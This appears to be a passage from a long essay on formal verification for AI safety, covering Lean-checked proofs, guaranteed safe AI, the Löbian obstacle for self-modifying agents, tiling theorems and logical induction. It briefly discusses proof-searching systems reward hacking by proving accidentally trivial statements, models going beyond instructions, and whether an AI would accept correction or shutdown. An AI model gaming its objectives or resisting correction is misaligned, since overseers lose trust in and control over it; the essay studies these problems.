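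A system that searches for any proof the kernel will accept is likely to find such mistakes, since a statement that is trivial by accident is much easier to prove than the intended one. This is reward hacking again, except that the fault is in the statement, not the checker. People can guard against it by reviewing statements before anyone tries to prove them. In the Lean project's benchmark, for example, people review each new problem and a program checks the solutions. The LocalCharts forum post *The Age of Proofs is over* draws a wider lesson from AlphaProof in the rest of its title, "the Time of the Definition has come".

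Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result doesn't match the written paper, the Hindustan Times reports in *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI said its models might have come up with two distinct proofs. If so, the result can be true even if the paper contains errors, and a mathematician who reads the paper to learn why the result holds is studying an argument that Lean never checked.

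Peter Woit, a Columbia University mathematician and blogger, asked in *Slopocalypse* whether, after Navier–Stokes, anyone could trust the Lean proofs of hundreds of other results. Hansen's finding is a good reason to check each formal statement, and each claim that a paper and a piece of code contain the same argument, before relying on them. It doesn't suggest that the kernel accepted a bad proof.

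In its next announcement, on 26 October, OpenAI said that its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain computations must take. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* reports that the models had found the proof ten days earlier and formalized it the next day. Three computer scientists, including Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, will nevertheless lead an independent review. Impagliazzo and Paturi formulated the hypothesis, so they are unusually well placed to judge whether the Lean statement expresses it.

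A checked proof also doesn't show that a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out. It doesn't help anyone understand the result either. Most important for safety, it doesn't assure us about the system that wrote it, because a model that produces a flawless proof could still go beyond its instructions later.

### From theorems to machines

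A mathematician can keep the proof and throw away everything else a model wrote. People who want an AI system to run a waterworks need it to act, and an action isn't a theorem that Lean could check. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes to check claims about the consequences of the system's actions instead. A system counts as guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which depends on three components:

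- A world model, which describes how the system's surroundings behave and how its actions affect them.
- A safety specification, which states exactly what must or must not happen in those surroundings.
- A verifier, which provides the assurance, for instance by a proof, that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model.

In a hypothetical example, a trained network controls the pump that fills a 100-litre tank. Each minute, it turns the pump on or off based on the price of electricity and the demand it predicts. Nobody understands how it makes this choice. In the world model, the pump adds at most 5 litres a minute, the level never rises while the pump is off, and the gauge is never wrong by more than 2 litres. The specification is that the tank never overflows. Engineers add a simple switch that keeps the pump off for the next minute whenever the gauge reads 93 litres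 or more.

A verifier can now prove that the tank never overflows. If the gauge reads less than 93, there are less than 95 litres in the tank, so a minute of pumping leaves less than 100. If the gauge reads 93 or more, the pump stays off and the level doesn't rise. So if the tank isn't overflowing at the start of a minute, it isn't overflowing at the end of that minute or any later one. The network doesn't appear in the proof, so the proof holds whatever the network does, as long as the network can't bypass the switch.

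The guarantee can also be an upper bound on the probability of violating the specification. Suppose the chance that the gauge is wrong by more than 2 litres is at most one in a billion in any given minute. A year has 525,600 minutes, and the chance that at least one of several failures happens is never more than the sum of their chances. So the chance of an overflow during the year is at most about 0.05%. If the chance of a gauge failure is instead one in a million per minute, the bound is 53%, which is useless. In 2013, Yudkowsky used the same arithmetic when he worried that small chances of failure add up over many self-modifications.

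This proposal requires much less than the argument from understanding does. The designers need an exact theory of the tank but not of the network's reasoning. The theory of the tank comes from engineering and measurement, and logic connects it to the guarantee.

A specification can still fail to capture what its writer intended. A network that never runs the pump satisfies the specification but leaves the town without water. An engineer would notice this omission at once, but a specification for "do no serious harm" is much harder to write, and no verifier can detect that someone forgot a clause.

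### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Even with a perfect specification, the guarantee fails if the world model is wrong. For example, the model might leave out rain that comes in through an open hatch and raises the water level while the pump is off. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires the model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification, which is hard to do in settings more complex than a waterworks.

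Andrew Dickson's main criticism of formal verification, in his 2024 LessWrong essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, was that proofs give guarantees about systems of symbols and not about the physical world. He argued that the dangers that worry people most, such as an engineered disease, involve living things too complex to model in the detail a proof would need. Even a good model wouldn't be enough, because one would also have to measure the starting conditions. He didn't expect advanced AI to remove these obstacles in time, since a system able to do so would itself be one of the systems people wanted guarantees about.

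*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* contains a partial answer. The world model doesn't have to be complete, and how much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where people use the system. Where the designers don't know something, the model can cautiously allow for more than can really happen. The tank's model, for example, assumes only that the pump will add no more than 5 litres of water, which is all the proof needs.

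But caution limits what a system can do, and how much depends on the subject. Assuming that a pump always delivers its maximum leaves a few litres of capacity unused. A cautious model of the human body would have to allow that a new molecule might do almost anything, so the only action anyone could prove safe would be not making it. Dickson's objection is therefore strong for systems that affect people's bodies or beliefs, where nobody has a model that is both cautious and useful. It is weaker for a pump or a warehouse robot, and weaker still for software, because people designed computers to follow exact rules and can state most of them.

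The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds speculative research, set aside £59 million to develop this approach through a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple initially directed. The plan was to build tools for writing and checking world models and specifications, and to try them in limited settings such as energy networks. Such networks are a sensible place to start because engineers already have good models of them and can measure how far the models depart from reality.

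For anything much larger than a tank, AI systems would probably have to write most of the world model, much as they now translate mathematics into Lean. Engineers would then have to judge whether thousands of lines of formal text correctly describe, for example, a power station. A verifier can't do this for them, because it takes the model and the specification as given.

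## A machine that must prove its successors trustworthy

The switch on the water tank is simple enough that engineers can prove everything they need to know about it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, covers a harder case, in which a machine has to verify a successor that also reasons. The paper gives the mathematics behind the "double need" of the 2013 dispute, the claim that both the designers and any machine that improves itself must understand reasoning.

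### An agent that acts only on proofs

Let T be a formal theory that includes Peano arithmetic and some axioms about the machine's surroundings. Call an action good if it either achieves the machine's goal or changes nothing that matters. The machine's one rule is to take an action b only after finding a proof in T that b is good. It may look for proofs in any way, including guesswork, because the rule concerns only the finished proof.

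Suppose this machine, the parent, considers building a faster machine, the child, which follows the same rule with the same theory. Building the child is an action too, so the parent needs a proof in T that everything the child does will be good. The natural argument is short:

1. The child does b only if T proves that b is good.
2. If T proves that b is good, then b is good.
3. So whatever the child does is good.

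The parent can establish line 1 by reading the child's program. The parent already acts on T's proofs, but this doesn't establish line 2, because each time the parent acts, it has a particular proof in hand. Line 2 covers all the proofs the child might ever find, and the parent has to prove it within T.

The parent would not need line 2 if it could predict exactly what the child would do and check each action, but then it would gain little from building the child. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required the parent to approve the child without knowing its future actions. They called this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

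### Why T cannot vouch for its own proofs

The formula □φ stands for "T proves φ". T can express this because every proof can be encoded as a number and checked by calculation, so □φ means that some number encodes a proof of φ. Line 2 has the form □φ → φ, where φ is the sentence "b is good".

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. So if T is consistent, it cannot prove □φ → φ when φ is "0 = 1". Because T can disprove 0 = 1, that case is equivalent to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent.

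Löb's theorem extends this limit from 0 = 1 to the statements that matter to the parent, those about actions. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) states that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. T can therefore prove that a proof of φ would be correct only if T can already prove φ itself.

The derivation uses three facts about T:

- (a) If T proves φ, then T proves □φ, because it can check the proof by calculation.
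- (b) T proves that if □(φ → ψ) and □φ, then □ψ, because one can join the two proofs by modus ponens.
- (c) T proves □φ → □□φ, because it can carry out the reasoning behind (a) itself.

It also uses Gödel's method for constructing sentences that refer to themselves. For any φ, there is a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". Let φ be "draining the town's reservoir is good", and suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves each of these lines:

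1. L → (□L → φ). From the definition of L.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)). From line 1 by (a).
3. □L → □(□L → φ). From line 2 by (b).
4. □L → (□□L → □φ). From line 3 by (b).
5. □L → □□L. By (c).
6. □L → □φ. From lines 4 and 5.
7. □φ → φ. The supposition.
8. □L → φ. From lines 6 and 7.
9. L. From line 8, which is equivalent to L.
10. □L. From line 9 by (a).
11. φ. From lines 8 and 10.

T has now proved that draining the reservoir is good without using any information about reservoirs. If T could prove, for every action, that the action is good if T proves it good, then T would prove every action good, and the machine's rule would permit anything. Because of this problem, known as the Löbian obstacle, a machine whose theory distinguishes good actions from bad ones can't use the three-line argument to approve the child.

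Suppose we try to avoid this obstacle by relaxing the rule, so that an action is acceptable if it is good or if T proves that it is acceptable. T can then prove that draining the reservoir is acceptable without proving that it is good, although one might expect any chain of such proofs to end in a proof that the action is good. By the new definition, if T proves that draining the reservoir is acceptable, then it is acceptable. T can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that draining the reservoir is acceptable.

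Real machines can search only for proofs up to some maximum length, but this limit alone doesn't remove the difficulty, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for bounded proofs (Critch 2016).

The obstacle is also different from the better-known fact that no program can answer every question about every other program. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student working on machine learning, pointed out in 2013 that engineers routinely work around that fact by choosing programs that are easy to analyse. A machine could likewise sort the possible states of the world into finitely many groups, work out which groups can lead to which, and adopt only changes whose effects it can trace this way. Benja Fallenstein replied that MIRI had started by asking for a proof with every modification. But the parent can't approve even a trivial change by the natural argument, because the changed machine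 would still act on proofs in T. Steinhardt's method avoids line 2 only for successors whose behaviour the parent can bound without relying on their reasoning, as the engineers did with the switch on the tank.

### Three generations with ever weaker theories

A theory can vouch for a weaker one. Let T₀ be the theory we started with. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, and let T₂ be T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁. Three generations of machines might then look like this:

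- The grandparent uses T₂, so it can approve a child that uses T₁.
- The child uses T₁, so it can approve a grandchild that uses T₀.
- The grandchild uses T₀ and can't, by this method, approve a successor that uses T₀ or anything stronger.

Starting with T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ only postpones the end by about a million generations. Starting with a theory that combines all of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on doesn't help. A machine with that theory could approve a child with any one of them, but it would have to choose one, say T₅₀₀, and the countdown would begin from there. Mathematicians can use ordinals to number theories beyond all the whole numbers, but every descending sequence of ordinals also ends after finitely many steps.

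Each generation also loses the ability to prove some theorems. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones, and the player always wins eventually. Peano arithmetic can prove this for monsters of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. If T₀ is Peano arithmetic, T₁ can prove the general statement, because T₀ can show that it has a proof for each height and T₁ assumes that those proofs are right. If a T₁ machine builds a T₀ successor, the successor can't prove this theorem.

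### Two escapes and their price

An alternative is an endless series of theories U₀, U₁, U₂, …, each consisting of Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that everything the next theory proves is true. A parent using U₀ could approve a child using U₁, and no generation would need a weaker theory than the one before. But U₀ can prove that raising every index by one turns a proof of a contradiction in U₀ into a proof of a contradiction in U₁. Its axiom rules out a contradiction in U₁, so U₀ proves its own consistency and, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, must be inconsistent.

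Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper includes a repair that changes the axiom of Uₙ to "if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then whatever Uₙ₊₁ proves is true." (ZF is the standard set theory, in which one can carry out most of mathematics.) Each machine can check its own n by calculation, so it can still approve the next machine. But raising all the indices now requires the condition to hold for every n, which would mean that ZF is consistent, and U₀ can't prove that.

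The repaired series goes on forever, and every theory in it includes all of Peano arithmetic. However, U₀ proves that if ZF were consistent, the old argument would work and U₀ would be inconsistent. From this it proves that ZF is inconsistent. A machine with this theory could approve any number of successors, but it would have a theorem that hardly any mathematician believes.

The other method uses a single theory and adds a name, κ, for an unspecified whole number. Under a new axiom, if κ is greater than 0, whatever the theory proves about κ is true of κ − 1. Suppose the child will act only on a proof that there will be no disaster for κ steps after its action. The parent can conclude that there will be none for κ − 1 steps after the child's action. The child acts one step after the parent, so if the parent also checks the step between their actions, it can conclude that there will be no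 disaster for κ steps after its own action. Parent and child can therefore use the same theory.

This theory is consistent because its axioms hold for every natural number κ. With κ = 0, the new axiom is true because its condition fails. If all the axioms are true with κ = 5, then everything the theory proves is true with κ = 5, which is just what the new axiom requires when κ = 6. The same step leads from any number to the next, so someone outside the system can take κ to be a billion or more. But no axiom in the machine's own theory specifies how large κ is, and it is unclear what the number would represent to the machine.

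Taken literally, the repaired series refutes premise 7 of the argument from understanding, the claim that no formal theory lets a machine reason about its own reasoning without losing power. But it does little to help anyone build such a machine, since a theory that is wrong about ZF is a poor foundation for a machine that does mathematics. The abstract of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* claims to show that one can avoid the obstacle, but adds that this only partly addresses the underlying puzzles.

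### What Yudkowsky did not claim

Yudkowsky considered two problems later in the paper more important than Löb's theorem, and he had no solution to either. One was how to describe a self-modifying agent with limited computing power. The other was how to check probabilistic arguments from an untrusted source. Because proof is monotonic, a proof that an action is good remains a proof whatever else the machine learns, so a simple checker can accept it even from an untrusted source. But a probability can fall when new evidence arrives, so an untrusted source could mislead the checker by showing it only the facts that favour a bad action, even if all of them are true.

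He defended the unrealistic set-up by comparing it to chess. A program that plays perfectly with unlimited computing power is very far from Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion. But he argued that somebody who couldn't describe the unlimited program would be too confused about chess to design a practical one. He admitted that he couldn't be certain the comparison held for self-modifying machines. DeepSeek built R1 without a theory of ideal reasoning, but that doesn't settle the question, because people decided how to train R1 and it did not have to approve its own successors.

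Yudkowsky did not expect the obstacle to block AI, and he acknowledged that people able to build AI might resolve it as a side effect of other work. In the same thread, a commenter defending the research wrote that the problem mattered specifically for a self-modifying AI that people want to be safe.

### Why ask for proof at all?

Given these difficulties, it is natural to ask why a machine should have to prove anything about its successors when it could test them. Yudkowsky's answer was about how risks accumulate. Suppose each self-modification has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance of getting through n modifications is (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ. Compare this with a machine that proves every modification safe from one fixed set of axioms, where there is a 1% chance that some axiom is false:

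| Modifications | Total risk, one in a million each | Total risk, proofs from the same axioms |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | at most 1% |
| 1 million | 63% | at most 1% |
| 1 billion | practically certain disaster | at most 1% |

For a thousand modifications, the independent risks are the better choice. For a billion, they leave a chance of survival of less than 1 in 10⁴³⁰. The proofs do much better because their failures are not independent. If the axioms are true, every theorem is true, however many there are. If an axiom is false, the machine may fail at the first modification or at the millionth, but a longer series adds no new risk.

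To keep the total risk at 1% over a billion independent steps, the risk per step would have to be about one in 100 billion. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take roughly 300 billion tests without a failure.

The argument assumes that the hardware running the proof checker is reliable, but chips sometimes make errors. A one-in-a-million chance of a faulty check would bring back the original problem. Engineers can reduce this risk by running each check on several computers and requiring them all to agree. If three computers err independently, each once in a million checks, all three will be wrong together about once in 10¹⁸ checks.

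Changing axioms are harder to deal with. "The gauge is never wrong by more than 2 litres" might be true this year and false next year. Each new axiom about the world adds a risk, and a billion generations of successors might adopt a great many. Yudkowsky partly anticipated this. He suggested proof only for certain kinds of self-modification during some stages of development, and expected at least the early ones to happen inside a computer chip, where events are highly predictable.

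Even then, the argument matters only if there are very many dangerous modifications. Fallenstein imagined a copy of Steinhardt's brain, running on a computer, that tries to become far more intelligent by editing itself billions of times while keeping its values. Fallenstein expected that if the copy relied on ordinary careful reasoning, it would lose its values, stop working, or notice the danger and make far fewer changes. The last outcome would be acceptable if a few thousand well-chosen changes were enough, and nobody in the exchange showed that they wouldn't be.

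### Risks that shrink, and risks that cancel

Sinick answered the reliability argument with an example in which the risk of failure shrinks at each modification. If the chances of failure are 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, they add up to 0.0111…, so the total risk is less than 2%, however many modifications there are. The argument above assumed that the risk stays the same at each step, which isn't necessarily true.

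Another participant asked what would make the chances fall. People or lesser AIs might solve problems for the machine between modifications, but the participant thought this would require implausible amounts of help and time. Sinick pointed again to the increasingly steady growth of the Chinese economy. His position is hard to defend by analogy, because his series reaches one in 100 billion by the tenth modification. Risks could fall much more slowly and still have a small sum. But for the total over a billion modifications to be 2%, the average risk has to be one in 50 billion, and an economy's record provides no evidence of such reliability.

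Steinhardt proposed a more general method that uses supermartingales, which he had applied in work on verifying the behaviour of systems with random disturbances. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value, given everything known so far, is never higher than its present value. Suppose we could give a machine a danger score that is a supermartingale between 0 and 1, where 1 means that a catastrophe has happened. If the score starts at 0.01, the chance that it ever reaches 1 is at most 1%. If that chance were higher, the expected score would eventually be above 0.01, which the definition rules out.

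For example, suppose the score starts at 0.01 and, at each step, either doubles or falls to 0 with equal probability. Six doublings in a row would take it to 0.64, and from there it rises to 1 with probability 0.64 and otherwise falls to 0. That last step is very dangerous, but the machine reaches it with probability only 1/64, so the total chance of disaster is 0.64/64, or 1%. The bound remains 1% even if a billion steps are possible. As with proofs, the total stays small because the failures are not independent. Whenever the score can rise, it must also have a sufficient chance of falling.

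Fallenstein thought this sounded mostly like a restatement of the goal, which is a good chance that there is never a failure. The condition on the score describes such a situation but not how to bring it about. Another critic said he wouldn't know where to start, or where the underlying statistical guarantees would come from. He argued that they couldn't come from testing, because every change of circumstances would invalidate the tests.

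Steinhardt accepted that it might be a rephrasing but considered it a useful one. It suggests a rule for action, such as letting a machine take a risk only if it expects to learn enough to reduce later risks by at least as much. He didn't specify a score for any actual AI, so Fallenstein's objection to what he had shown stands. But the objection also applies to proof, because "Prove that your successor is safe" restates the goal until somebody supplies true axioms about the successor and an exact definition of "safe".

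The supermartingale weakens the case for logic in particular. The reliability argument is a good reason to want failures that don't accumulate independently, but probability theory can also describe them. Someone would still have to show that a machine's danger score meets the supermartingale condition. For a billion steps, that would probably take a mathematical argument about the machine's design, since no series of tests could be long enough.

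### A machine that is almost certain about its own probabilities

Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz tried to weaken the obstacle by replacing truth with probability in a 2013 draft, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. Tarski had proved that the language of arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences. The four looked for a way to assign probabilities to every sentence of a language that can describe those probabilities.

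A machine that assigns probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities cannot always know those probabilities exactly. Suppose it could, and take the sentence "this sentence has a probability below 0.5". If the machine gives the sentence a probability below 0.5, it can deduce that the sentence is true and should give it 1. If it gives the sentence 0.5 or more, it can deduce that the sentence is false and should give it 0. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) derives a similar contradiction from the sentence "this sentence does not have probability 1", using the rule that if a sentence has probability 1, then the claim that it has probability 1 also has probability 1.

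The team's principle of probabilistic reflection requires slightly less. If the probability of φ lies strictly between a and b, the machine is certain that it does. The troublesome sentence now gets a probability of exactly 0.5. This causes no contradiction because the machine is certain that the probability lies within any range around 0.5, however narrow, such as 0.499 to 0.501, but never becomes certain whether it is below 0.5. The team proved that a coherent assignment of probabilities with this property exists.

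The proof doesn't provide a practical way to calculate the probabilities, however, and in 2013 nobody had a rule by which a machine could use them to choose actions or approve successors. (*Logical Induction*, a theory from 2016, supplies a computable relative of the principle and a theorem about self-trust.)

Steinhardt thought MIRI had oversold the result. He argued that people predict their own future behaviour tolerably well, and Gödel's and Löb's theorems seemed to him an odd place to start because human reasoning was so far from running into trouble with them. Christiano agreed that somebody at MIRI had overstated the result's significance, but he didn't think the example of people made the question uninteresting. He replied that people do reason that their decisions are good because their beliefs correspond to reality, and that no known formal framework captured this. Steinhardt's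 example supports Beckstead's expectation that builders will get past the obstacle somehow, but Christiano wanted to know how they would do it.

### Demski's agents, which compare instead of prove

Stuart Armstrong observed in April 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't show that probabilistic agents would trust their successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some basic results of this kind. In these results, the agent compares the expected value of rewriting itself with that of leaving itself alone, rather than having to prove that a successor is good. A property "tiles" if an agent that has it is not motivated to change it.

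Demski and colleagues used updateless decision theory, in which an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit itself to beforehand. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has just seen heads and cares only about what can still happen will refuse. But before the toss, being willing to pay is worth $45 on average, half of $100 minus half of $10. An agent that knew beforehand that it would refuse would therefore want to rewrite itself to pay. An updateless agent already pays, so it doesn't have this reason to rewrite itself.

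Their simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses a plan for every possible situation in one calculation. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that results depend on how the agent behaves, not on how it is built. For every plan in which the agent rewrites itself, there is then an equally valuable plan with the same outward behaviour and no rewriting, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues didn't find this very satisfying, because the agent works out everything at the start. No earlier stage has to trust a later one, and nobody could build a powerful agent that way.

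A more realistic agent decides one situation at a time, but it may fail to coordinate with itself. For example, it might have to press a red or a green button on two occasions, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, pressing red is worth $4 and pressing green $2, so it presses red. Such an agent would have a reason to rewrite itself. One can prove that it tiles by assuming that these coordination failures never happen, but that assumes nearly all of what the proof was meant to show.

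The third main theorem comes closer to the Vingean principle. Suppose a rewrite today would force the agent to take some particular action tomorrow. The proof has five steps:

1. By a fairness assumption, the rewrite is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewrite today and then taking that action tomorrow anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best pair of actions for today and tomorrow.
3. The agent expects to do at least as well if it chooses the best action for today and leaves tomorrow's to its own later calculation of the best pair.
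4. It is certain that this calculation will pick the same action as its ordinary decision rule.
5. It knows that it will follow that rule tomorrow. So the rewrite is worth no more than the best thing it can do today without rewriting itself.

The agent trusts its future self because it knows how it will decide, without needing to know which action it will take tomorrow. The parent in the 2013 paper needed this kind of trust, and the agent gets it without losing any power.

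Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions are strong. Each rewrite must change only one future choice and must not lead to further rewrites, whereas the machines that worried Yudkowsky might change everything a billion times. The agent must also calculate expectations about its own expectations, which runs into the limits of self-reference that Christiano's team had studied. Step 3 requires the agent to know or overestimate the value of tomorrow's best action before knowing what that action is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

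*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes step 3 by letting the agent's estimate fall short by some amount ε. The error carries through the proof without growing, so no rewrite can look more than ε better than making no change. But an agent with a persistent error might still prefer a rewrite by a small margin. The error will remain an obstacle unless it shrinks towards zero as the agent learns, across all the rewrites the agent might consider.

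These theorems apply equally to agents with good and bad goals, so stability alone doesn't make an agent safe. Demski and colleagues therefore hope to extend the idea beyond self-modification. They want to know whether people could trust an AI, in the sense of having no reason to wish it were different, and whether an AI could trust people enough to let them correct it or shut it down. They say the theorems are still far from giving practical advice on these questions.

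The main thing missing is an account of agents that haven't had time to think everything through. Updateless agents rely on their earliest beliefs, but a reasoner that has barely started calculating may have almost arbitrary beliefs about mathematics, so it would be foolish to stay committed to plans based on them. Such an agent is uncertain about statements that known axioms already settle but that it has not yet worked out. Demski and colleagues call this computational uncertainty (others call it logical uncertainty), and they think any realistic tiling theorem will need a theory of how to reason under it.

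## Logical induction: a formal theory of reasoning before proof

Demski and colleagues need a theory that covers questions such as whether the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of pi is a 7. The axioms of arithmetic already settle this, but nobody has the computing power to work it out. Most people would put the chance at about 10%. Their uncertainty is logical. Unlike uncertainty about how a coin landed in another room, they could in principle remove it just by thinking for longer.

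In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI proposed a theory of such judgements in *Logical Induction*. It describes how a reasoner with limited computing power could assign probabilities to mathematical sentences and improve them while it waits for proofs.

### Why no program can get all the probabilities right

Ordinary probability theory does not allow the 10% probability. Under its laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "the digit is a 7" is a theorem, and since every statement implies a theorem, "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain that the digit is a 7. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument shows that the probability must be 0. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, conclude that reasoners can't be uncertain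 about logical facts if their probabilities respect basic logical constraints.

A computer cannot always calculate the correct answer of 0 or 1, because no program can calculate coherent probabilities for all the sentences of arithmetic. Probabilities are coherent if every theorem gets 1, every sentence with a disproof gets 0, and the rest obey the laws of probability. Suppose a program P could calculate such probabilities. We could then write a program Q that runs P to get the probability of the sentence "Q outputs 1". Q outputs 0 if that probability is 0.5 or more, and 1 otherwise.

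- If Q outputs 0, arithmetic can prove this by following the calculation, so the sentence has a disproof. P should have given it 0, but gave it at least 0.5.
- If Q outputs 1, the sentence is a theorem. P should have given it 1, but gave it less than 0.5.

So P is wrong about Q either way. The statistician I. J. Good had recognized the conflict between probability and limited reasoning by 1950. Some later proposals let a reasoner break the law about implication until someone proves that A implies B, but they don't settle what probability B should have in the meantime. One could also give every sentence a probability of 0 and change it to 1 when a proof appears. This eventually gives every theorem the right probability, but it doesn't help anyone who needs an estimate before then.

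### A market in mathematical sentences

Garrabrant's team replaced the requirement of exact coherence with the requirement that nobody could reliably make money by betting against the reasoner's probabilities. The setting is like a database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs, so that the list of theorems grows each "day", meaning each round of the calculation. Each day the reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence, and it has to buy and sell shares at those prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so the price serves as a probability.

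A trader is a program that places orders each day, based on the prices up to that day. It must be efficient, meaning the time it takes to compute its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. Its orders must also depend continuously on the prices, so a tiny change in a price never causes a sudden jump in an order.

We value a trader's shares before any proof arrives by considering every "world" that is still open. A world labels each sentence true or false, consistently with "and", "or" and "not", and is open on a given day if it makes all the theorems listed so far true. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and the worlds open on each day, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits.

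The worlds are needed because arithmetic leaves some sentences undecided. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that if a market paid out only on proof, traders would be betting on provability. Shares in an undecided sentence and in its negation would both be worthless. In every world, however, exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the pair of shares is always worth $1.

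This criterion is a weaker version of an old argument for the laws of probability. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a person who breaks those laws will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who knows a single theorem you don't can also get you to accept such bets, so by that standard only someone who knows every theorem is rational. Garrabrant's team requires only that the reasoner withstand bookmakers whose own computing time is limited.

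### Selling both sides for $1.20

Suppose a sentence φ and its negation ¬φ both have a price of $0.60. A trader sells one share of each and receives $1.20. In every open world exactly one of them is true, so the trader owes $1.00 and keeps $0.20. This profit doesn't depend on which sentence is true or whether anyone ever finds out. If the prices never change, the trader can do this every day and make $200 in 1,000 days without any risk. A market that keeps these prices is therefore not a logical inductor.

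If the prices are p and q, a trader can sell p + q − 1 shares of each sentence, or buy if this number is negative. This follows the rule against sudden jumps, which selling a whole share whenever the prices add up to more than $1 would break. The trader's profit for the day is (p + q − 1)², which is 4 cents when both prices are $0.60. In a logical inductor the total of these profits can't grow without limit, so p + q must approach 1.

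Sudden jumps in a trader's orders would cause trouble with the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 0.50", the market's version of the self-referring sentence that Christiano's team had to deal with. A trader that switched abruptly from buying it to selling it at 0.50 would trade at every possible price. If the trader's orders change continuously, it neither buys nor sells at some price in between.

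### How the algorithm sets its prices

The team proved that a program can run such a market. It works in three stages.

1. List the traders. The program goes through all pairs of a trading program and a permitted time limit, and ignores any trading program that doesn't produce a valid order in time. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on this list. The kth trader starts on day k, so only finitely many are active on any day.
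2. Cap their budgets. For each trader k and each whole number b, the program makes a copy that scales down its orders whenever it might otherwise lose more than $b in some open world. It multiplies that copy's orders by 2^(−k−b) and adds up the orders of all the copies to form one combined trader. With these weights, the combined trader can never lose more than $2. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, so could the combined trader, because some copy has a large enough budget never to need the cap, and a fixed fraction of an unlimited gain is still unlimited.
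3. Find prices at which the combined trader can't profit. Take any set of prices, and raise each one by the number of shares the combined trader would buy at those prices, or lower it by the number it would sell, stopping at 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one set of prices stays the same under this adjustment. At those prices, the combined trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't make a profit.

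For example, suppose there is only one sentence and the combined trader buys 0.7 − p shares when the price is p. The adjusted price is p + (0.7 − p), which is 0.7 for any p. So 0.7 is the fixed point, and at that price the trader buys no shares.

The program searches through fractions until it finds prices so close to a fixed point that the orders on day n can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. The total gain therefore stays below $1, however long the market runs. So the combined trader doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

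### Patterns, frequencies and calibration

*Logical Induction* lists 17 properties that people have wanted from a reasoner of this kind. Its algorithm was designed to have only two of them: a program can compute the probabilities, and nobody can exploit them in practice. Ten more followed as theorems, which is good evidence that the criterion is more than a trick for getting one desirable result.

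One of these theorems is that the price of each sentence converges. If a price kept swinging between 0.40 and 0.60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices are also coherent, although no program can calculate them exactly.

More surprisingly, a sentence's price can approach 1 long before the sentence is proved. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this for all inputs at once. The nth sentence, which says this about input n, can be proved by running the program, but the proof might not arrive until day 2ⁿ. On day n, a trader could buy a share of the nth sentence if its price is below 0.99, then wait for the proof before buying again. It would gain at least a cent each time and never have more than $1 at stake. No efficient trader can do this forever, so the price of the nth sentence on day n must approach 1 as n grows.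 By day 50 it may already be close to 1, with the proof still about a quadrillion days away. The paper compares this to G. H. Hardy, who learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

Where there is no such pattern, the prices approach the right frequency. For example, if no efficient method can predict the distant digits of pi, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 0.10 for ever more distant digits and stays there until the digit is calculated. If the price stayed at 0.15, a trader could sell a share in every such sentence and make an average of 5 cents on each. Mathematicians haven't proved that the digits are unpredictable in this sense, so the result for pi depends on assuming they are.

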